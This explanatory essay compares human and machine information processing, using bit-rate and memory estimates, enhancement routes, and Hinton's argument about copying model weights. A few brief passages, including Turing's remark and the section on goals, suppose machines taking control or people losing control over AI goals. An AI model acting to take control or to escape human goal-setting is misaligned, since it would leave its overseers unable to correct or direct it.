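# Can enhanced humans keep pace with machine intelligence in processing information?

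## What does it mean for humans and machines to compete in processing information?

Humans and digital computers both take in, store, process and transmit information. Computers already do much of this faster than people, and they copy information more accurately. People may find ways to enhance themselves by using genetics, connecting electronics to the brain, or turning a brain into software. The question is whether enhanced humans could match machines over the long run, and what would happen if they could not.

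*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) argues that competition for any scarce resource rewards whoever can expand the supply. Expansion uses more resources, including memory and attention, which creates new demand. Sandberg expected this loop to drive exponential growth in information processing until technology or the laws of physics stopped it, or until civilisation entered some other regime. The argument concerns the total amount of processing a civilisation does, not who does it or who owns the equipment. It is consistent both with a society of ordinary people using ever larger computers and with one in which computers have replaced people.

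### Bits, and what a system does with them

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. If a fair coin lies under a cup, lifting the cup yields one bit. If a ring is equally likely to be under any of eight cups, three yes-or-no questions will find it, because each can halve the number of cups left. Learning the ring's position therefore yields three bits. In general, learning which of N equally likely possibilities is true yields log₂ N bits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, Shannon (1948) defended the logarithm partly because it fits the intuition that two punched cards should have twice the capacity of one. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the average information gained is lower. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields only about 0.47 bits per toss on average,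 because the result is usually easy to predict.

Bits also measure storage capacity. Shannon noted that a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit. Capacity is an upper limit on the information a device holds. If a million-bit memory chip contains only zeros, a reader who already expected that learns nothing from it.

A weather observer with a thermometer illustrates the four operations. Encoding turns a state of the world into a pattern in a physical system. If the thermometer has 64 marks, each reading encodes up to six bits. Storage keeps the pattern available, in the observer's memory or in a logbook. Processing, in the narrow sense, turns patterns into other patterns, as when the observer averages a week of readings. Transmission reproduces a pattern somewhere else, as when the observer telephones a reading to a forecasting office.

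Sandberg defined information processing as the storage, modification and transmission of meaningful patterns in a physical system. Encoding, the step that gets a pattern into the system, is worth naming separately because human senses and machine sensors do it very differently. What counts as meaningful depends on the observer, so Sandberg set meaning aside and required only that the system be able to turn one arbitrary stored pattern into another with high reliability. This makes a brain and a data centre comparable, and it gives every bit equal weight, whether it records gossip or physics.

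A system's information-processing capacity is how much information it can encode, store, transform and transmit in a given time with given resources. Throughput is a narrower measure, the rate in bits per second at which the system turns information into distinguishable outputs. The definition of capacity includes resources because if a machine matches one person at a hundredth of the running cost, its owner gets a hundred times the capacity for the same money.

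### Three routes and three claims

Enhancement means raising a person's abilities above the ordinary human range by biological or technical means. Biological enhancement changes the brain itself, through drugs or by selecting or editing genes. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Advocates hope it could let a person use a computer's memory and speed almost as their own. An emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain, and making one from a person is called uploading. An uploaded person would run on the same kind of hardware as the machines.

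People who worry about falling behind machines often treat three separate claims as one. The gap claim is that machines can have a far greater capacity to process information than unenhanced humans. The no-catch-up claim is that enhancement cannot close this gap while keeping enhanced people recognisably human. The displacement claim is that the gap would cause humans to lose their livelihood, control or existence.

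Suppose that machines run a million times faster than brains and that uploading works. The gap between machines and unenhanced humans would be as wide as ever, but an uploaded person might have closed it, so the first claim would be true and the second false. This depends largely on what "recognisably human" means. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) imagined uploaded people trading in a computer network alongside purpose-made AIs. The uploads do badly because each has to simulate a body and translate all data into things that a human mind can see and touch. They can reduce this extra computation by removing the simulated body, then the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, then some of their inner thought processes, until they compete well and are no longer human. Someone with a looser definition of "human" could accept this whole account and still say that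 humans had caught up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a hardware argument for the claim that enhanced humans cannot catch up with machines. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he wrote that the ultimate limits of processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex, however much it is enhanced. This argument doesn't apply to uploads, which are human minds run on computers. It also leaves room for large gains from enhancement. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a guide to his 2014 book, Bostrom thought that biological enhancement alone might produce a weak form of superintelligence, but that brain-computer interfaces probably would not.

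Arithmetic shows how the first two claims can hold without the third. In his early 1990s essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalled that William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits. Shanks published the result in 1873, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer passed a billion decimal places in a few months. No plausible drug or gene will let anyone do that in their head. Mathematicians kept their posts and benefited from the new machines because they had other skills to offer. The clerks who calculated tables for a living, and whose job title was "computer", had less to offer beyond calculation and lost their work.

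### How the question arose

The worry that machines will surpass people is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

The first detailed proposals were for people and machines to work as partners. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" with very many channels working in parallel. The computers of the day were fast and accurate but could do only one or a few elementary operations at a time. Because their strengths were complementary, he wanted to couple them tightly, with people setting goals and judging results while machines did the routine work in between. His evidence was a log of his own working hours from 1957. About 85 per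 cent of his "thinking" time had gone on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours making six experiments comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. This is a sample of one, as he admitted, though most researchers would recognise the experience. Licklider did not expect the partnership to last, because he thought machines alone would dominate in the distant future. He argued for making good use of the interim, which he thought might last ten years or 500.

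Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, started from the same bottleneck in his 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He observed that people act on the world only through limited motor channels and rely on information from limited senses. He proposed to reorganise what goes through these channels, without changing the channels themselves, by improving artifacts, language, methods and training. One of his examples was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that could copy any line the writer swept it across. Easier redrafting would let the writer follow more complicated trains of thought, which would make new working methods practical. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) measured success by how well and how quickly a person comes to understand and solve a complex problem. Such gains are real, and they don't require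 a person to produce more bits per second. But they don't always help people keep pace with machines, because a programmer can often give the better method to a computer too.

The British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Enhanced humans could catch up with a machine of fixed ability given enough time, but to catch up with Good's machine they would have to improve faster than it does. Good nevertheless opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) by stating that human survival depends on building one early.

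Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) makes all three claims. He argued that even machines no cleverer than people would win in competition, because they would cost far less to make and maintain, work tirelessly and be able to operate in space. In the long run, the "sheer physical inability" of humans to keep up would push the ratio of people to machines towards zero. He considered genetic engineering as a remedy but dismissed it as building robots out of protein, which is stable only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure. He offered uploading as an escape for "the egomaniacs among us".

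Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) made this picture widely known. According to the extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, its thesis was that human culture would soon be able to pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. Moravec regarded the machines as humanity's children and was fairly cheerful about the prospect, so his forecast should be judged separately from his approval of it. His timetable also changed. In 1978 he thought that machines might think as well as humans within ten years, but the 1988 book, as Moravec (1998) recalled, put humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers forty years away.

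In the mid-1990s, the engineers Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick calculated in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* that the brain is already close to the best that neurons allow, and they called the silicon computer its new competitor. They argued that organisms survive by extracting and using information about their surroundings, so more efficient processors may one day supplant *Homo sapiens*. The last step of this argument is weak because natural selection works on things that reproduce and need the same resources. The computers of the 1990s did not reproduce, and people decided how many to build.

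By late 2026 AI systems do a good deal of the intellectual work that Good had in mind. In November the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, October 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best forecasting bots. AI systems still have more trouble with physical tasks. The best language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts when the testing firm Artificial Analysis had models control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks (*Can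 language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026).

### Why capacity is not the same as intelligence

Moravec had described a much greater unevenness in *The Universal Robot*. He estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. He attributed this to evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection had organised large parts of the brain for seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning was recent and the brain did it inefficiently. A ratio of human to machine ability based on one task may therefore be badly wrong for another.

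Cochrane and colleagues avoided this difficulty by defining intelligence as a function of how much memory a system consults per unit of time and how fast information comes in. They expressly left out whether the system uses clever algorithms to choose its response. This simplification is sensible for estimating the physical limits of a brain, but it leaves out too much to be an account of intelligence. For example, finding one name in an alphabetical list of a million takes 500,000 comparisons on average when reading from the top, but only about 20 when checking the middle name and discarding the wrong half each time. A computer that makes a thousand comparisons a second and uses the second method finishes in a fiftieth of a second, while a computer a thousand times faster that reads from the top needs half a second.

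According to Sandberg (2018), better algorithms may do as much for computing as faster hardware, but they are hard to predict or bound. Capacity is therefore an unreliable guide to performance. A machine with far more capacity than a brain may use it poorly, and a modest machine may suddenly improve a great deal without new hardware. Engelbart would have added that people improve in this way too. He traced the intelligence of a complicated computer program down through its layers to the transistors, found no single layer that contained it, and concluded that it depended on organisation.

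A system also needs access to the physical world. Sandberg listed limits on acquiring information and on acting on physical surroundings among the constraints that his physics did not cover. A vaccine trial has to wait to see whether people catch the disease, so a computer that analyses the results in a second instead of a day shortens the trial by only one day. A machine's advantage in capacity shrinks when work consists mostly of waiting for physical events. Machines are much less constrained in mathematics or programming, where they can check their own results.

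Goals matter most to the displacement claim. Capacity affects how well a system can pursue an aim, but it doesn't determine which aim the system pursues. The same data centre could run a hospital's records or a campaign to take over its owner's rivals. Licklider assumed that people would set the goals of his partnership, "at least in the early years". If people can keep setting the goals, a very large gap in capacity might leave them richer and still in charge, but a much smaller gap could be enough for them to lose control if they cannot.

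## How much information can an unaided human take in, keep and pass on?

People take in information far faster than they can act on it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, while human behaviour has a throughput of only about 10. The lower figure is based on nearly a century of measurements, ranging from laboratory reaction times to memory championships. The prospects for enhancement depend a good deal on whether 10 bits per second limits thinking itself or only how people express their thoughts.

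### Counting the bits in behaviour

Any movement seems to contain more information the more finely someone measures it. A hand's position has far more possible values when measured to the nearest micron than to the nearest centimetre. Zheng and Meister avoided this problem by considering only people with a definite task. When a typist copies a manuscript, pressing a different key changes the text, so it counts as a different action. Yawning, blinking or taking 92 milliseconds over a keystroke instead of 91 doesn't change the text, so it counts as noise.

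Suppose an observer who has not seen the manuscript tries to predict what the typist will do in the next second. The observer's uncertainty is the entropy H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the probability of action a. An observer who knows the manuscript may still be uncertain, because the typist makes random mistakes. If H(A|C) is this remaining uncertainty, the typist's information rate is I = H(A) − H(A|C). H(A|C) is zero if the typing is perfect.

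An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters per word, that makes 10 keystrokes per second. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each keystroke would carry almost 4.8 bits. But English is easy to predict, as anyone can confirm by guessing the letter after a "q". Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text in 1951, and his results suggest about one bit per character. The typist's rate is therefore:

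2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

One bit per character may be too high. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) had language models play Shannon's guessing game with much longer texts. The models' predictions kept improving with more preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. Under one explanation the paper considers, English carries less than half a bit per character once the reader has worked out what kind of text it is, which would put the typist below 5 bits per second. The rate depends partly on how well the observer guesses, so it is not an exact property of the typist.

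Speech is only slightly faster. A comfortable pace for a spoken presentation is 160 words a minute, which gives 13 bits per second by the same method. A comparison of 17 languages found a higher rate, about 39 bits per second in all of them, but that figure still includes some redundancy, so the true rate is lower.

Blindfolded cube-solving partly separates perception from movement. The competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits during inspection, or about 11.8 bits per second. In speed cards, contestants memorise the order of a shuffled pack and must retain it until five minutes after first seeing the pack. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record holder memorised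 one in 12.74 seconds, or nearly 18 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister made similar calculations for many other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
| Responding to one of several lights | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris (top players) | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
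| Inspecting a cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards (2018 record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30–50 |

These rates span a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is only an order of magnitude. Several come from champions, and most people would be slower. The highest rate, 40 bits per second, is the least certain. Viewers saw 16 drawings for half a second, and most viewers could name two. If each name is one of 1,000 familiar nouns, two names carry about 20 bits, which gives 40 bits per second. But this was a short burst, and nobody showed that a viewer could keep up that rate for a minute.

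### What reaches the senses

The estimate for the senses comes from the eye. A cone, the type of cell mainly used for daytime vision, signals by changing its voltage over a range of about 100 millivolts. The noise is about one millivolt, so a cone can signal roughly 100 distinguishable levels. With a bandwidth of 20 hertz, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives it a capacity of 20 × log₂(100²), or about 270 bits per second. The six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister rounded this to a billion and divided it by the typist's 10 bits per second to get a ratio of 10⁸.

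The ratio depends on where one measures, because the retina compresses the image before sending it to the brain. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and at 50 electrical pulses per second and two bits per pulse, they carry at most 100 million bits per second, which reduces the ratio to 10⁷. The figures for the eye are also maximum rates, which real scenes rarely reach. Neither correction comes close to removing the discrepancy. A single neuron in the cortex, at its ordinary, fairly slow firing rate, transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person does.

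Most people feel that they see far more than this. Zheng and Meister attribute the feeling to the fact that people can look at any part of a scene and find detail there. A reader who keeps their eyes on one letter in this line can name only the letters close to it. Stories of photographic memory are also weak evidence of a higher rate. One artist became famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he had correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have learned 10,000 bits in a 45-minute flight, or about 4 bits per second. One experiment from 1970 does imply around 100 bits per second, but it involved a single person, who seemed to combine two random-dot images she had seen on different days, and no supporting reports followed.

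### Is this a limit on thought?

The experiments measured how quickly people turned information into correct answers or movements in tasks with a known set of possible outcomes. The claim that thought has the same speed limit is an inference from these results.

Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that slow fingers and tongues are not the bottleneck, because people take in information at about the same rate as they put it out. If hands were the bottleneck, blindfolded Rubik's cube solvers would memorize the cube quickly and spend most of their time turning it, but they divide their time roughly equally between the two. This is good evidence that faster hands would not help much with cubes, but weaker evidence about thinking in general, because researchers can only find out what someone perceived by having them do something with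 it.

Zheng and Meister's most direct estimate of the speed of unconstrained thought comes from the game Twenty Questions. One player thinks of a thing, and the other tries to identify it with up to 20 yes-or-no questions. If the guesser usually wins, the first player was choosing from about a million (2²⁰) possible things. The choice takes a few seconds, which gives 10 bits per second or less. But the game reveals only the final choice, and the player may have considered and rejected several other things first.

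*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, treats whether people have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings as an open empirical question, because all existing estimates come from people using natural bodies and fixed tasks. It also explains why the measured rate should be low. Somebody solving a Rubik's Cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. Each turn requires precise control of many muscles and constant correction by touch and sight, but only the decision counts toward the measured rate.

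Several neuroscientists object to leaving the rest out. Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had ignored the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. He and a colleague, Pruszynski, took up the dispute in a 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* paper, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Sauerbrei objects more to applying the figure to the whole brain than to the figure itself. A person who trips on a kerb while talking makes a rapid series of corrections without losing track of the conversation, so the nervous system as a whole must process more than 10 bits of useful information per second.

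In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle estimated how much information it takes to describe the body's posture as it moves. He took 14 major groups of joints, allowed each 10 positions and sampled them 10 times a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This overstates what the brain has to specify, because it treats every combination of positions as equally likely. Knees and elbows move smoothly, so their current position largely predicts where they will be a tenth of a second later. Angle, who works for the implant company Paradromics, accepted that people make decisions slowly, but objected that a decision rate leaves out most of experience. He imagined a game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a picture of a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each picture calls for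 a one-bit decision, but the player also sees a particular cat, aims, throws and feels the ball leave their hands. A robot that took the one-bit order and did the throwing would spoil the game.

Throughput is a very poor guide to how much processing went into a choice. In Angle's joke about *Hamlet*, the prince spends a whole soliloquy choosing between two options, so by this measure he produces at most one bit. A mathematician who works for a year and decides that a conjecture is false also produces at most one bit. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, used about 650,000 artificial neurons to turn a 1.2-million-bit picture into a 10-bit label. A machine that prints a million bits per second has 100,000 times a person's throughput, but it may not be doing 100,000 times as much processing. The low human figure therefore supports the claim of a gap in output but doesn't settle how the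 brain compares in processing.

### How much people remember

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores memories largely in the strengths of its synapses, the connections between neurons. Zheng and Meister multiplied about 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 60 terabytes (they gave it as roughly 50). They regard this as a great overestimate, because it assumes every combination of strengths would produce a working brain.

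The estimate of 5 bits per synapse comes from microscopy. According to Practical Neurology, researchers at the Salk Institute reconstructed rat brain tissue and could distinguish 26 sizes of synapse, equivalent to 4.7 bits. Using a newer method, the Salk Institute (2024) reported 24 categories of synapse strength and 4.1 to 4.6 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* measured the small protrusions on which many synapses sit and found only 1.9 to 3.4 bits in each, which would reduce the brain's total capacity to 24 to 42 terabytes. The review *Evolution of the human brain* gives a much lower capacity of 1.25 terabytes.

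Counting strengths may also miss some storage, because learning can change which neurons connect as well as how strongly. *Cellular computation and cognition* estimates that if each of 10¹⁰ neurons in the cortex could make or break connections with just 10 others, the wiring alone would hold 10¹¹ bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. There is also some doubt about whether synapses hold lasting memories at all. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, notes that the hippocampus, a region important for memory, replaces most of its spines every two weeks, while memories can last for decades. He suspects the lasting record is inside the cell nucleus, in which case the number of synapses would be a poor guide to how much people can remember.

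Another approach is to estimate how much information a person ever takes in. Someone who learned 10 bits every second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. At the card champion's rate, the total would be about 7 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes, even if each of its three billion bases separately controls some feature of the brain's wiring. By these figures, the brain has about 10,000 times as much storage capacity as it needs.

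In *How Much Do People Remember?*, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) had already reached a lower figure of around 10⁹ bits, or about 125 megabytes, from experiments on what people retain. He estimated how fast information enters very long-term memory and how fast people lose it, and separately analysed how much information people need for tasks that depend on memory. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, a summary of his work, reports that people remembered close to two bits per second whether the material was visual, verbal or musical, and that the lifetime total is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

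Landauer's total is about a thirtieth of Zheng and Meister's, but the two are compatible because his estimate uses a learning rate one fifth as high and allows for sleep and forgetting. Landauer also thought that the brain's hardware could hold far more than people functionally remember, and he speculated that this extra capacity makes human recall so flexible. On that view, the extra terabytes are not free to store more knowledge, because the brain already uses them to retrieve memories.

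Both estimates would be too low if people learn a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister tested this idea against experiments in which researchers raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes. Kittens normally see edges at angles across the full 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. If a kitten's brain adapted perfectly, it learned log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The total stays small because the statistics of a scene are much the same across the field of view, so the brain doesn't need to learn them separately for each point.

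This account of stripes is convincing, but it covers only one sort of unconscious learning. A child learning to ride a bicycle adjusts the control of many muscles over hundreds of wobbles, and neither card-memorising nor recall tests would detect this learning. Zheng and Meister accept that some unconscious route into memory is conceivable, but say that nobody has convincingly proposed one. A few gigabytes is a reasonable estimate for facts and events, but it remains a guess for everything else until somebody measures such skills.

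### One thought at a time

Much of the difference between the senses and behaviour arises because the senses work in parallel and deliberate thought does not. The retina's million output fibres all carry signals at once, and the first visual area of the cortex has about 10,000 modules, each handling its own small patch of the scene. But people given two quick tasks in close succession can't respond to the second until they have dealt with the first, a delay psychologists call the psychological refractory period. *Artificial Stupidity* lists two other bottlenecks alongside it: people briefly fail to notice new things just after seeing something important, and they can hold only a little in visual memory.

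The same restriction applies outside the laboratory. A guest at a noisy party can follow one conversation, but not all of them. Chess grandmasters examine lines of play one at a time, even though examining many at once would give them an enormous advantage. Practised actions are partly exempt, which is why people can walk while they talk.

Neuroscientists don't know why deliberate thought is serial. Imprecise neurons are an unlikely cause, since a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as well as the whole monkey can. Researchers also don't find many duplicate neurons. Nobody has identified the limited resource that psychologists often say tasks compete for, and the brain seems to have plenty of neurons. A realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only 2,000. A fruit fly flies, navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000, and the human prefrontal cortex,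 which is important for planning and decisions, has about 5,000 times as many.

Zheng and Meister discuss an evolutionary explanation. The earliest nervous systems probably steered small sea creatures towards food. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it needs to make only one decision at a time, and human thought may have inherited this restriction. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't identify the circuits that enforce the restriction today. Zheng and Meister themselves suggest that the prefrontal cortex needs its billions of neurons for switching between tasks. When a driver looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer, the brain must extract a different few bits at each glance and use them differently. They admit that this suggestion is speculative. Most experiments could not have detected such a role for the prefrontal cortex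 because their subjects repeat one simple task.

The speed of each train of thought may have a separate cause. Jiang describes the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's proposal that muscles help set the timing of brain activity. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, but their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies, perhaps because mammalian muscles all contract on a similar timescale and the brain's commands have to arrive when the muscles can use them.

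These causes matter because each would call for a different enhancement. More input is the least promising. The brain already discards nearly everything the senses send it, so a person with a third eye would probably discard more. Zheng and Meister predict for similar reasons that brain implants won't raise the rate. If the limit comes from how the brain organises its work, changing that organisation might raise the limit. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador was more pessimistic in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, saying that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". He could be right, but it is hard to be confident that engineers can't change the limit before anyone knows what causes it.

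Spare neurons alone would not be enough for a second train of thought. If the prefrontal cortex is busy with switching, a second train would need either more tissue or some loss of flexibility. Meister points out that 1,000 parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each would narrow the gap between the rates of thought and the senses. Their total would be 10,000 bits per second, about a fifth of the speed of an old dial-up modem. A chess player could use them to examine 1,000 lines at once, but would still have to choose a single move.

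## What can digital systems do with information that brains cannot?

Nobody can copy a lifetime's learning from one brain to another. An artificial neural network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the others, and any computer that can run the network can load the list. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, bases much of his argument for the superiority of machines on this difference.

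### Hinton's argument

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton argues that exactly the same model can run on physically different digital computers because engineers use a lot of energy and precise manufacturing to make every chip follow instructions in the same way. If one machine is destroyed, its owner can load the weights onto another and keep running the model.

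Identical copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose a thousand machines start with the same weights and each reads a different batch of text. Each calculates how to change its weights to predict its own batch better. The machines then average these changes, and all apply the result. With two machines, if one reads a chemistry textbook and calculates that a particular weight should rise by 0.02, and the other reads a law textbook and calculates that it should rise by 0.04, both raise it by 0.03. Each copy has then learned something from a book it never read. Averaging works because a given weight does the same job in every copy.

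Brains can't pool their learning by sharing connection strengths. No two people have the same neurons connected in the same way, so a synapse in one brain has no exact counterpart in another. Even a complete list of one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else's brain.

Hinton calls this kind of processing mortal computation. He introduced the term in his 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm, an alternative to backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. Backpropagation works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed, which requires a good model of what the hardware did. Hinton imagined cheap, low-power analog hardware that learns to exploit its own quirks, such as chance variations in how its parts connect. The resulting weights suit only that device, so the computation, like a brain's, is mortal: "it dies with the hardware"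 (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*).

Kleiner points out that "mortal computation" has two possible meanings. It may be an ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows, in which case someone who measured the device well enough could copy its knowledge. Or it may depend on physical properties outside the standard theory of digital computing, in which case copying its knowledge this way might be impossible.

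A young mortal device can still learn from an old one by imitating its outputs, a process Hinton describes as slow and painful. Pupils learn in much the same way at school. They watch a teacher solve problems and try some themselves, and their synapses change until their answers match the teacher's.

Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person because copies of a model pool what they learn. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page quotes him as saying in a June 2025 lecture that these copies are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". His argument strongly supports the claim that there is a gap between digital systems and brains in storing and transmitting information, but it has less to do with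 how well a system uses its knowledge.

### Forty seconds or 13,000 years

A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The time needed to pass them on is:

- over a 400-gigabit link: 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ bits/s) = 40 seconds
- by speech at 39 bits per second: 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 39 = 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,000 years

Both the model and the link are realistic. Kimi K3, an open model, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). Data centres already use 400-gigabit network adapters. Licker, Hu and colleagues used many of these adapters at once to update a trillion-weight model in 1.3 seconds (*fabric-lib*, 2025).

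They built this system for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. Many copies of the model attempt tasks, a separate group of machines uses the results to adjust the weights, and the new weights go back to all the copies. This is very close to Hinton's picture, but copying on this scale takes effort. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) found in *WeightBridge* that processors in one production system spent up to 27 per cent of the running time waiting for weights. Processor speeds are also rising faster than the speeds of the links between them. The machines that train a model often divide, order or compress its weights differently from the machines that run it, so the software has to convert the weights as well as send them. Jiang and colleagues cut the average waiting time by a factor of up to 42 with better software, which suggests that much of the delay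 was avoidable.

The 13,000-year figure is more misleading than the 40-second one, because nobody needs to dictate a trillion weights. Even machines send far more bits than they have learned. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports an argument that a reward that only marks an answer right or wrong provides at most about one bit per attempt. In a training round of 10,000 attempts, such rewards supply at most about 10,000 bits, but the trainers may then send out 16 trillion bits.

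### How much a weight holds

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small language models can store by training them on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units in which models read text) drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. If a trained model's predictions let someone write down a sequence in 200 bits, the model must have stored the other 504. Morris and colleagues increased the number of sequences until the total each model stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

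Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount stored per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits stored nothing measurable. These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might store more information.

Other researchers got lower figures with other material. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li used invented facts and found that a model stored about 2 bits per weight when it saw each fact 1,000 times. They estimated that a model with 7 billion weights could therefore hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) points out that their models stored only half as many bits per weight when the facts were rarer. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found about 0.8 bits per weight. Tan and colleagues measured adapters, small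 sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model.

| What the network stored | Bits per weight | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random text, 32-bit weights | 3.8 | Morris and colleagues |
| Random text, 16-bit weights | 3.5 | Morris and colleagues |
| Random text, in adapters | 2.0–3.4 | Tan and colleagues |
| Invented facts, seen 1,000 times | 2 | *Physics of Language Models* |
| Invented facts, seen 100 times | 1 | *Saying, Not Knowing* |
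| Random labels | 0.8 | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* |
| Invented facts, after compressing weights to 4 bits | 0.7 | *Physics of Language Models* |

At 2 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model would hold 2 × 10¹² bits, or 250 gigabytes, which would take about 1,600 years to recite at 39 bits per second. This estimate of capacity is a large extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides some indirect support for it. Li asked 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size over the whole range.

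The 250 gigabytes is about 2,000 times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers, but only about 60 times the most that Zheng and Meister think a person could learn in a century. Hinton's "thousands of times" therefore depends on Landauer's lower estimate. The brain doesn't seem to be short of raw storage. By most estimates of synaptic capacity, it has room for tens of terabytes, while a trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes. But people can't fill this storage quickly or copy out its contents.

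A message can be much shorter when the receiver already knows a lot. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 1.15 million weights for a model with 1.5 billion. Anyone who already has the model needs only the adapter, which is less than a thousandth of the size. The adapter stored about 2.3 million bits, which would take 16 hours to say aloud. People benefit from shared knowledge too. A doctor who tells a colleague "appendicitis" transmits only a few bits, because the colleague already knows the symptoms, the risks and the usual operation from training.

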